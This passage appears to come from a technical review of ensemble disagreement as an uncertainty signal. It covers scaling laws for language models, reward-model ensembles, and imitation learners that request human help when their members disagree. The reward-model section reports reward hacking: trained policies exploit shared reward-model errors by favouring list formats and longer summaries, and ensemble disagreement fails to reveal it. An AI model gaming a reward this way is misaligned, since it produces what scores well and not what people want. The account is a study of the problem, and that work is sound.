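| 0.4 and 0.1 | 1.609 | 0.067 | 1.542 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

The bottom row has the largest error but no disagreement. If the second token had been correct, the same two predictions would have had a low loss of 0.105, again with no disagreement. A score computed only from the members' predictions cannot distinguish these two cases.

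### How spread falls as language models grow

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured 72 combinations of public models on web text from August 2026, chosen to limit overlap with the training data. Within the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, they compared models that differ only in their random seed. DataDecide provides two series, one trained on the C4 text collection and the other on Dolma. A fifth series pairs Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size, whose training differs in more than the seed. The researchers also trained a sixth series themselves, made up of models that predict text one byte at a time.

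In every family, spread fell roughly as a power law, N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters. The shared part also fell, with a larger exponent. The last two columns show the decreases these exponents imply for a tenfold increase in model size.

| Family | Parameters per member | Spread exponent | Shared-error exponent | Fall in spread | Fall in shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70–405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 37% | 48% |
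| DataDecide C4 | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide Dolma | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen pairs | 0.5–15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.4–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Byte-level models | 0.9–170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

The Pythia row leaves out the two smallest sizes. With all five sizes, starting at 14 million parameters, the spread exponent is 0.138, so the fit depends on which models are included. Either way, the spread exponents for the public families range from 0.118 to 0.200. Mutual information fell at similar rates, with exponents from 0.117 to 0.194.

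For DataDecide C4, a tenfold increase in model size multiplies spread by 10^(−0.162) = 0.69 and shared error by 10^(−0.240) = 0.58. If each small member has 100 units of avoidable error, with 9 visible as disagreement and 91 shared, the larger members have about 6 visible units and 52 shared ones. The 9-to-91 split is close to the one measured at 76 million parameters. Disagreement falls by almost a third, but its share of the avoidable error rises from 9% to nearly 11%.

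A threshold chosen for small models would therefore flag too few inputs in an ensemble of large ones. The rise in the visible share is encouraging, but the models still share about nine tenths of their avoidable error. Extrapolating the central fits for the public families to a trillion parameters gives a visible share between 17% and 33%.

The finding that the visible share rises with model size also depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats (natural-log units) per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. For DataDecide C4, the visible share would fall with size if the true value were below 0.201. The fall in spread does not depend on this estimate. In DataDecide and Delphi, larger models also trained on more data, so size alone may not explain their exponents.

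### Whether the remaining spread marks the right inputs

A detector can work with little disagreement if the models disagree on the inputs it should flag. In the Pythia ensembles, disagreement fell fastest on easy tokens as the models grew, so hard tokens accounted for a growing share of it. Disagreement could be several times higher on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on web text, although it still fell with model size.

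Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether spread predicts the error at individual positions in a text. They used a stronger model's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities. For the largest Qwen pair, spread explained 54% of the variation in error, while one model's entropy explained 10%. For the largest Pythia models tested, spread explained 35% and entropy 27%. For the byte-level models, entropy predicted error better than spread at every size.

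The results for large public models are the opposite of those on photographs, where Xia and Bouganis found that a single network's entropy detected unfamiliar images better than mutual information did. This is probably because text often has many acceptable next words, so high entropy need not indicate ignorance. The test also favours spread because it does not count mistakes that the stronger model shares with the members, and the stronger model for the Qwen pairs was itself a Qwen model.

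With the same training compute, most ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model. The fitted laws predict that two-model ensembles will have the lower loss once models are large enough, because spread falls more slowly with size than the gain from enlarging a single model. For DataDecide C4, the predicted crossover is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member.

### What members lose by sharing their training

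Late branching is a cheaper way to build an ensemble. The engineer trains one model part of the way, copies it, and continues training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their byte-level models and compared the results with fully separate training. If b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total,

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

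Branching after 10% of training loses about 31% of the spread, and branching halfway loses about 63%. For a pair of models, branching halfway saves only a quarter of the total training compute, since each copy must still run the second half separately. Branching after 90% would lose about 82%, but this is an extrapolation, because the latest split tested was at 62.5%. The formula must also be wrong at 100%, where the copies are identical and no spread remains.

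Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the resources each copy needs by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices. After the latest split, pairs of LoRA copies had a quarter to a half of the spread of copies in which all the weights continued to train, or roughly 9% to 18% of the spread between fully separate models. The LoRA copies also used a different optimiser setup, so the restriction to small matrices may not explain the whole gap.

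Penalizing agreement between a late-branched pair raised their spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but their average loss rose by nearly as much as the spread, or slightly more. Abe and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they rewarded disagreement on familiar images.

An ensemble fine-tuned from one base model is an extreme case of late branching, because its members share all their pretraining and differ only in a short final stage. The formula does not give their spread directly, because it describes continued training on the same kind of text, while fine-tuning usually introduces a new task. Members can disagree about what the new task requires. But like heads on a frozen network, they may all lack a feature that the base model failed to learn.

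### Two accounts of collapsing disagreement

Larger models might disagree less because each one already behaves like an ensemble. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) first studied actual ensembles, dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups and treating each group's averaged prediction as a single member. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, mutual information between them shrank, and the AUROC from using it to detect SVHN house numbers slowly fell.

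Averaging reduces the disagreement between groups. If each group is a large random sample of possible networks, all the groups' averages approach the same prediction. The networks within each group still disagree, and the total mutual information is the sum of the between-group and within-group parts. An engineer can recover the lost signal by comparing individual networks instead of group averages.

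Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts like an ensemble by averaging over many internal units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images as the networks grew wider. Yet AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly, so a smaller signal can still rank inputs well. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separate networks. However, when scored by entropy, the sub-networks detected unfamiliar images less well than the original network did. Kirsch acknowledges that these results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

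The scaling laws show spread falling with model size, in line with Kirsch, but at a slower rate. Averaging ten independent predictions cuts their variance to a tenth, and for similar predictions, spread is proportional to variance. If a tenfold larger language model behaved like ten independent small ones, spread would fall by about 90%. In the public families, it fell by 24% to 37%. Averaging also removes only the visible part of the error, whereas in larger language models the shared part fell faster. Internal averaging might contribute to the decline, but it cannot be the main effect of size.

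Disagreement can also be low in networks of ordinary size. A graph neural network processes linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule, by repeatedly combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five such networks on eight data sets and found that the members made nearly identical predictions. On classification tasks, an ensemble gave the correct answers less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, whereas the gain in well-known image experiments was about 20%. Ensembles of ten did no better, and the gains remained small under covariate shift, when more disagreement would have been useful.

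On one task, the networks estimated traffic speeds on roads without sensors. The ensemble's loss was 2.39, slightly below a single network's 2.51 but much worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same bell curve everywhere. Its uncertainty was low across the map and sometimes peaked at the sensors, where the speeds were known.

Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to smoothing. All members fit the labelled items, so they differ little there. Combining neighbours' features makes each member's predictions change gradually from one item to the next, so the differences between members must also change gradually. These differences can become large only at items poorly connected to the labelled ones. The researchers prove such a bound for tasks that label individual items in a graph, but the proof does not cover their tasks on whole molecules.

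As with the language models, most of the graph networks' error is shared. But here the cause is the architecture, which a law based only on parameter count would not predict. The graph networks also show that members with different weights can make nearly the same predictions. In the byte-level language models, late-branched copies had more similar weights and less spread. Averaging the graph networks' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which shows that the weights clearly differed, yet the networks computed almost the same function.

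### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds in reward models

Reward models can be used to test how much shared pretraining matters. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's responses. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, or select the responses that score highest. This shifts responses away from the reward model's training data and towards ones it mistakenly scores too highly, a problem called reward hacking.

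In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from different seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed more on responses selected for high reward, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. When used to select the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses more than half the time.

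The researchers then compared ensembles of five on summaries of Reddit posts. They measured how often the summary with the highest ensemble score beat one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward models at the largest size | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

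The gain from using an ensemble more than doubled when its members differed in pretraining seed rather than only in fine-tuning seed. When a separate language model was the judge, this advantage remained significant for summaries but not for helpful dialogue. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the two kinds of ensemble hardly differed. Each pretraining run also used a different sample of the same text collection, so the benefit may come partly from the data as well as from the starting weights.

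In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles among cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixtures of the two. The models had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7% to 50%. For most of the models that Yang and Park fine-tuned repeatedly, changing the fine-tuning seed affected accuracy much less than changing the pretraining seed.

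Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30% accuracy. An ensemble fine-tuned from one randomly chosen base would usually contain only poor models, while an ensemble built from five separate pretraining runs would include at least one of the 15 better models about 24% of the time. Yang and Park did not test ensembles or disagreement, so this result supports using different pretraining runs only because they make an ensemble more likely to include a better model.

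Later reward ensembles still often share a base because pretraining is expensive. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring heads on one frozen Gemma-2B model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Sharing the base reduces storage from about 90 gigabytes to 9. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads. That fits the branching results, since LoRA lets members differ inside the network.

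Even ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds did not eliminate reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model against such an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the human data had that format. Summaries doubled in length. The individual reward models rewarded the same features, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, which penalises disagreement directly, usually did no better than using the mean alone.

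Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas for this failure. Suppose J models score each response, and their errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ. If the scores are on a common scale, then

variance of the averaged error = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their mean. With five models and σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 cuts disagreement from 0.80 to 0.16, while the variance of the averaged error rises from 0.20 to 0.84. The ensemble becomes more unanimous and less reliable at the same time.

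Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can determine the shared error from the scores alone. If a response's true quality were one point higher and every model's error one point lower, the scores would not change. Measuring shared error therefore requires an outside check on quality. A single noisy check is not enough, because its mistakes look like errors shared by all the models. Two checks with independent mistakes, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct and a judge from outside the ensemble, can separate the checks' mistakes from the models' shared error.

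## Simulated trials of imitation learners guided by disagreement

Cohen's imitator weighs every demonstrator model on a list, which is impractical for robots. Practical systems train a few policies on the same demonstrations and measure how much their actions differ. Some hand control to the demonstrator when the policies disagree too much. Others penalise disagreement, so that the learner practises staying where the policies agree. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly in simulation, where a crash does no harm.

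### Letting the learner act only when the ensemble agrees

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use the members' mean action ā as the learner's proposal. During training, the learner acts only if two conditions hold:

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ

variance of the members' actions ≤ χ

Here a* is the demonstrator's action, and the engineer chooses the thresholds τ and χ. If either condition fails, the demonstrator acts. As in DAgger, the demonstrator labels every state visited, and the engineer retrains the ensemble after each round.

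Menda and colleagues call the conditions the discrepancy rule and the doubt rule. Suppose the limit on the squared gap between the learner's mean action and the demonstrator's is τ = 0.04, the limit on the variance is χ = 0.01, and the demonstrator would steer at 0.2. If two members propose 0.1 and 0.2, the squared gap and the variance are both 0.0025, so the learner acts. If they propose 0 and 0.4, their mean matches the demonstrator's action by luck, but the variance is 0.04, so the doubt rule gives the demonstrator control.

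Ideally, the permitted gap between the learner's action and the demonstrator's would depend on the danger. A car can safely stray further from the demonstrator's steering on an open road than beside a wall. The learner cannot measure how close it is to failure, so Menda and colleagues use unfamiliarity instead. They assume that demonstrators keep a safe margin, which makes states unlike the demonstrations more likely to be close to failure. They acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the demonstrator has to pass close to danger. If the demonstrator drives through a narrow gate every day, the gate becomes familiar to the learner, but a small steering error there still causes a crash.

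The researchers first tested the rules on balancing an inverted pendulum, with an ensemble of ten networks. The pendulum's state has only two numbers, angle and speed, so they could map where each rule let the learner act. They adjusted the thresholds so that both rules permitted the same share of states. The doubt rule permitted states close to the labelled ones, while the discrepancy rule permitted scattered patches, some of them dangerous, where the learner's action happened to match the demonstrator's.

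In a further test with fixed thresholds, a run failed if the pendulum reached a state from which the demonstrator could not recover. The doubt rule had no failures in 180 runs (six rounds of training, repeated 30 times), which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%. The discrepancy rule had failures at both thresholds tried. The stricter threshold reduced failures but also slowed learning.

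The other task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body with six joints learns to run. Menda and colleagues compared the learner's score when it ran alone with the combined score when the demonstrator could still take over. For any given loss in combined score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Applying both rules always raised the combined score, but improved the learner only slightly, and only at one setting. The task has no defined failure, so these scores measure safety only indirectly.

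### Adding an estimate of success and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, address bottlenecks with a second trigger. Their robot requests help if the variance among five policies is high, or if it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. The policies train on different resamples of the demonstrations. The risk of a state is 1 − Q, where Q estimates the robot's chance of reaching the goal, slightly discounted for delay. A network learns Q from recorded steps:

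target for Q = 1 if the state is a goal, and otherwise 0.9999 × Q at the next state

A state 100 steps from certain success therefore has a Q of about 0.99. A state where the ring in the robot's gripper usually jams has a low Q, even if the robot has been there many times.

The engineer sets a budget for interventions, such as 1% of steps, instead of choosing thresholds by hand. The threshold for each score is its 99th percentile over the states the robot has visited. Once a human takes over, the robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median, so interventions are fewer but longer.

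In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Behaviour cloning had 45 human demonstrations, and every other method started from 30. The interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps shared between robot and human. SafeDAgger requests help when a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the human's, and LazyDAgger makes the interventions longer. With HG-DAgger, the human watches throughout and decides when to take over. The workload columns give averages over successful training episodes.

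| Method | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger, disagreement only | 49 | 18 | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 | 12 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
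| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

Disagreement and risk were equally useful for training, and using both worked much better than using either one. When help was available in the final test, disagreement alone led to more successes than risk alone, although 20 episodes is a small sample. On a harder task, stacking one block on another, the full method succeeded without help in 52 of 100 trials, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger, 31 for disagreement only and 8 for risk only.

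The budget limits how often the robot requests help, but not how long the human stays in control. In the ring task, the human took 4,153 of the 10,000 steps under ThriftyDAgger and 1,705 under HG-DAgger. The extra human data probably explains some of ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate. It cannot explain all of it, because the risk-only version had 2,555 human actions, also more than HG-DAgger, but succeeded less often.

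Hoque and colleagues measure the human's burden as the number of interventions times the effort of each switch, plus the number of human actions. By the averages in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less work than LazyDAgger only if each switch takes more effort than about 52 actions. Switching can take that much effort for someone with another job to do. Ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 under LazyDAgger, and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards instead of 20.9. The participants also intervened less often (7.9 times against 10.0) and took fewer actions (179 against 220).

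In a small physical test, a surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. Without help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10. With help, both succeeded in all 15. Behaviour cloning never succeeded.

A low intervention count is not a sufficient goal. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that withholding necessary help can undermine safety even as it reduces the supervisor's work. LazyDAgger, for example, used the fewest human actions of the established interactive methods but succeeded in only 11 of 20 trials when help was available.

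### Random network distillation as the trigger

An imitator can also detect unfamiliar states without an ensemble. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) measure how unfamiliar a state is by its random network distillation error. Their method, RND-DAgger, requests help when this error is more than twice the average on the training data. The demonstrator then keeps control until the error has stayed below the threshold for a minimum number of steps (5 or 30, depending on the task).

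This trigger depends only on the state, so the demonstrator can do something else while the learner is in control. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule, however, requires the demonstrator's action at every step. Human demonstrators may also choose different actions in the same state, which makes comparing actions noisy.

Biré and colleagues ran their tests on a racing game, a version of HalfCheetah and navigation through a 3D maze, with programs as the demonstrators. In a separate test, they also gave EnsembleDAgger the same kind of minimum time. Performance in the table is the success rate, except on HalfCheetah, where it is the task's score.

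| Task | Method | Performance | Handovers | Demonstrator's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 368 | 16,664 |
| Racing | EnsembleDAgger | 95.2% | 2,785 | 31,394 |
| Racing | EnsembleDAgger, minimum time | 93.5% | 77 | 18,216 |
| HalfCheetah | RND-DAgger | 2,490 | 708 | 11,968 |
| HalfCheetah | EnsembleDAgger | 2,489 | 1,452 | 21,535 |
| HalfCheetah | EnsembleDAgger, minimum time | 2,502 | 315 | 13,474 |
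| Maze | RND-DAgger | 71.7% | 1,214 | 16,173 |
| Maze | EnsembleDAgger | 62.6% | 2,871 | 51,434 |
| Maze | EnsembleDAgger, minimum time | 70.7% | 2,034 | 48,125 |

The minimum time accounts for a large part of RND-DAgger's apparent efficiency advantage over the original EnsembleDAgger. In the maze, the minimum time removed nearly all of the difference in success. On HalfCheetah, RND-DAgger without a minimum time needed 1,985 handovers, more than EnsembleDAgger's 1,452. The 77 handovers in the racing game are misleading in the other direction, because the demonstrator was in control almost all the time.

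The remaining difference in the maze, about 16,000 steps against 48,000, arises largely because EnsembleDAgger needs the demonstrator's action even while the learner is in control. A trigger based on variance alone would not need it, but Biré and colleagues did not test one. Their results therefore support long interventions and triggers that do not compare actions, but they do not show that random network distillation detects unfamiliar states better than disagreement does.

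In the racing game with a human demonstrator, RND-DAgger did about as well as HG-DAgger and took less of the person's time. However, the person had to take control immediately when asked. Biré and colleagues warn that this may be impossible or dangerous in a fast-moving real environment, and suggest predicting the need for help early enough to warn the person.

### Whether variance matches human judgement

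*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) argues that high ensemble variance often doesn't coincide with the moments when a person would intervene. It gives two examples from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In one, the car ahead turned suddenly and the human supervisor saw a need to intervene, but the variance stayed below the threshold for requesting help. In the other, a more skilled learner was handling a curve safely, but the variance exceeded the threshold.

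The missed request is an example of shared error, since all the ensemble members can agree to keep going when they should brake. The needless request comes from a threshold that stays fixed as the learner improves.

Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), trains a network to predict whether the demonstrator would object to an action. The training target is −1 for the demonstrator's action and +1 for the learner's action if it differs enough from the demonstrator's in the same state. Another loss term passes high values back to earlier states, so AIM can request help before the learner makes a mistake. It requests help when the network's output exceeds the 95th percentile of outputs on the learner's own data.

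Each method could involve the demonstrator in up to 2,000 training steps. After training, AIM completed 82% of drives on new roads without help, close to the demonstrator's 84%. EnsembleDAgger completed 60%, ThriftyDAgger 58% and behaviour cloning 33%. In MiniGrid, where an agent opens a series of doors to reach a goal, AIM succeeded in 63% of episodes after about 400 demonstrator actions. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 42% and EnsembleDAgger in 38%, each after about 2,000 demonstrator actions.

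These large gains are weak evidence about human judgement because the demonstrator in these comparisons was a trained neural network. In the opening phase, the demonstrator intervened whenever its action differed enough from the learner's, and AIM trains its own network to predict that difference. People, however, may tolerate a large difference on an empty road and object to a small one near a pedestrian.

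Without the term that passes values back to earlier states, AIM completed only 57% of drives, slightly fewer than EnsembleDAgger. Most of AIM's advantage therefore depends on anticipating mistakes, which variance at the current state cannot predict. But predicting future outcomes is not enough by itself, because ThriftyDAgger also estimates future success.

### Disagreement as a cost

When no demonstrator is available to answer queries, the learner can instead practise avoiding unfamiliar states. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, propose a method called DRIL:

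1. Train five policies on resamples of the demonstrations, then leave them fixed.
2. Train a separate policy, the learner, by behaviour cloning.
3. Let the learner act, and charge it a cost based on how much the five policies disagree about its chosen action.
4. Alternate between a cloning update on the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning update that reduces the cost.

The disagreement about action a in state s is the variance of the five probabilities πᵢ(a|s). If these are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.154. DRIL compares this variance with the 98th percentile of the variance on the demonstrations. The cost is −1 if the variance is at or below that level and +1 if it is above. A cost of −1 is a reward, so the learner gains from every additional step with low disagreement. If the cost were the raw variance, every step would add to the total, and the learner might end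 the episode early to keep the total low.

The learner needs the cloning loss because staying in familiar states does not guarantee progress. Brantley and colleagues describe a row of four states with a reward in the last. In the third state, the demonstrator steps forward 90% of the time and backward 10%. A learner that always steps backward there never reaches the reward, but the ensemble may disagree very little about its moves because they all appear in the demonstrations. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019), which rewards the learner for low random-network error instead of low disagreement, has no cloning loss and can fail in the same way.

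Brantley and colleagues tested DRIL on six Atari video games, using 1 to 20 demonstrations from a trained program. DRIL beat behaviour cloning on most games, often by a wide margin, and in many cases matched the demonstrator's performance with only a few demonstrations. The researchers could not get meaningful results from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's and rewards the learner for behaviour that the network classifies as the demonstrator's. The table gives scores with three demonstrations.

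| Version | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL | 556 | 287 | 2,033 |
| DRIL with Monte Carlo dropout instead of an ensemble | 581 | 205 | 2,125 |
| DRIL with raw variance as the cost | 422 | 71 | 1,266 |
| DRIL without the cloning loss | 102 | 78 | 538 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 257 | 3 | 690 |

The combination did far better than either part alone. Dropout scored slightly higher than the ensemble on two of the games, so DRIL does not seem to need separately trained members.

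DRIL made less difference on six continuous-control tasks, including simulated walking and landing. Behaviour cloning sometimes matched the demonstrator from three demonstrations, which left little drift to correct. DRIL was clearly better than cloning only on Walker2D, a two-legged walking task, with five or fewer demonstrations. GAIL did somewhat better than DRIL on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but worse than both DRIL and cloning on two other tasks.

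The learner must enter unfamiliar states during practice to discover that they are penalised. DRIL therefore suits tasks with a good simulator, but is risky for a robot that practises in the real world.

### What DRIL's regret bound requires

Brantley and colleagues prove that, over T steps,

learner's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + 3uκεT

The term u bounds the harm a single wrong action can do, as in DAgger's guarantee. The theorem assumes realizability, a finite number of actions, and a training procedure that always gets within ε of the lowest possible loss. The new quantity, κ, measures how well disagreement separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

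For a set U of states counted as familiar, let α be the largest factor by which any policy in the class can visit a state in U more often than the demonstrator does. Let β be the smallest variance among the ensemble's members for any action in any state outside U. Then κ is the lowest value of α/β over all choices of U.

Inside U, the learner's errors are at most α times its cloning loss, because it visits each state at most α times as often as the demonstrator. Outside U, every step adds at least β to the disagreement loss, so the learner's total loss can be low only if it rarely goes there. The demonstrator's policy has a combined loss of at most 2ε, and imperfect training adds at most another ε, which gives the factor of 3.

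In an example with three states and two actions, the demonstrator never visits the third state. Brantley and colleagues draw each ensemble member's action probability there uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of about 1/12. The demonstrator covers the other two states well enough that α is at most 1, so κ is at most about 12. Each wrong action adds 1 to the loss, so u is 1 and the bound is 36εT, while cloning's loss can reach εT². With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 3.6 and cloning's loss can reach 100. In 500 simulated trials of this problem, DRIL's loss was always low. Cloning did well on average but very badly in some trials, especially with few demonstrations.

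The example assumes a diversity that a real ensemble may lack. Suppose the learner can reach a state that the demonstrator never visits, and all five networks choose the same wrong action there with near certainty. If U leaves out this state, β is close to zero. If U includes it, α is infinite, because the demonstrator's share of visits is zero. In both cases κ is enormous, so the bound provides no useful guarantee.

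Disagreement among ensemble members does not always help, because DRIL scores only the action the learner takes. If some members would go up and others down, but none would go left, the variance in the probability they give "left" is close to zero. A learner that goes left is then rewarded as if the state were familiar. The cloning loss does not prevent this, since it applies only to demonstrated states.

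### Training members to act alike

An ensemble can also control the system, usually by averaging its members' actions. In *Swarm Behavior Cloning*, Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2025) found that this average can be a poor action when the members disagree. They trained six policies on one demonstration of landing a simulated spacecraft and rated the actions using the demonstrator's estimates of their value. At one step, the average was rated lower than all six individual actions.

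Their remedy is to train the members together with the loss

sum of ‖πᵢ(s) − a‖² over members + λ × sum of ‖hᵢₖ(s) − hⱼₖ(s)‖² over layers and pairs of members

where a is the demonstrator's action and hᵢₖ(s) is the activity of member i's hidden layer k. The second term pushes the members towards similar internal features, and so towards similar actions. They used four members and λ = 0.25.

On eight simulated tasks, this ensemble was almost never worse than an ordinary one and was clearly better on the larger tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, it scored 0.72 on HalfCheetah with eight demonstrations, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary ensemble. The average distance between members' actions fell by almost 44% on BipedalWalker and by 11% on the four-legged Ant. Some of this reduction may come from better control, because an ensemble that stays close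 to the demonstrations encounters fewer states where its members would differ.

These gains are surprising if the only goal is to be close to one correct action a*. In that case, squared error follows the same pattern as the classification losses of Abe and colleagues:

‖ā − a*‖² = average of ‖aᵢ − a*‖² − variance of the members' actions

so for a given average error among the members, more variance makes the mean action better. The identity is less useful when several actions are good but those between them are not. Steering left or right around an obstacle may be safe, for example, while the average hits it. Members that act through their average should therefore choose the same side.

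The detector requests help when the ensemble members' steering varies enough, so the members need to differ if the demonstrations do not determine which side is safe. If joint training makes them all steer right, the variance is close to zero and the system acts without asking for help. That is harmless if both sides are clear, but dangerous if an unfamiliar object blocks the right side.

A detector can work equally well when its ensemble disagrees less. For example, halving every variance leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so AUROC stays the same and the engineer only has to lower the threshold. Detection suffers if training reduces disagreement more on unfamiliar states than on familiar ones. Nüßlein and colleagues measured disagreement over whole episodes without separating familiar from unfamiliar states, and did not test novelty detection.

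An engineer can avoid the conflict by using different policies for acting and for detecting. DRIL already does this, since its learner acts alone and the five other policies only supply the score. A group trained to act alike could control a robot while a more varied ensemble is used to determine when the robot should request help, though the engineer would have to train and run both.

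## Simulated trials in deliberately changed environments

Learners trained with EnsembleDAgger and its successors reached unfamiliar states mainly through their own mistakes. Researchers can also create unfamiliar states deliberately, by training a learner in one simulated environment and testing it in another with different roads, physics or goal positions. Even a learner that copies its demonstrator perfectly will then receive inputs that the demonstrations did not cover.

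### Choosing a driving plan by its worst score

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) introduces Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), an imitation learning method for driving. RIP uses an ensemble of density models, each trained on a different resample of the demonstrations. Each model estimates how likely the demonstrator would be to drive a given plan, which is a sequence of future positions for the car, in the current scene. The model predicts a bell curve for each position from the scene and the earlier positions, then multiplies the positions' densities to score the plan.

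Write q_k(y) for the density that member k gives to plan y. The car searches for the plan with the highest score under one of two rules:

worst-case rule: score = lowest ln q_k(y) over the members

average rule: score = mean of ln q_k(y) over the members

Both rules add a term that favours plans ending near the destination. The disagreement about a plan is the variance of ln q_k(y) across the ensemble members.

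Suppose a car that has never seen a roundabout considers two plans that end equally close to its destination, and three members score them as follows:

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight across the island | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Follow the curve | −4 | −5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −5 | 0.2 |

The average rule selects the plan that crosses the island, because −4 is higher than −4.5. The worst-case rule selects the plan that follows the curve, because −5 is higher than −9. The average rule is still fairly cautious because it averages logarithms, so one very low score can outweigh several good ones. If the third member had scored the first plan at −11, that plan's average would have been −4.67, and both rules would have selected the curve.

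Cohen's imitator and basic RIP both use the minimum over plausible models, but only Cohen's imitator queries an expert for help. Basic RIP follows the best plan it can find, even if at least one member rates every plan as very unlikely.

### Results on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues trained RIP on an autopilot program's driving in one town of CARLA, a driving simulator. They tested it ten times on each of the 27 routes in CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built from routes with features that the demonstrations lacked. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The table compares RIP with a single density model and with a "best-case" rule that uses the highest score from any ensemble member.

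| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best-case rule | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average rule | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst-case rule | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The best-case rule did no better overall than a single model, so the gain came from giving weight to low scores and not just from having more models. Neither of RIP's own rules was clearly better than the other. The evidence for RIP is strongest on hills and roundabouts, because on unusual turns the standard errors are as large as its lead. With RIP, the car still failed on more than half of the roundabout drives.

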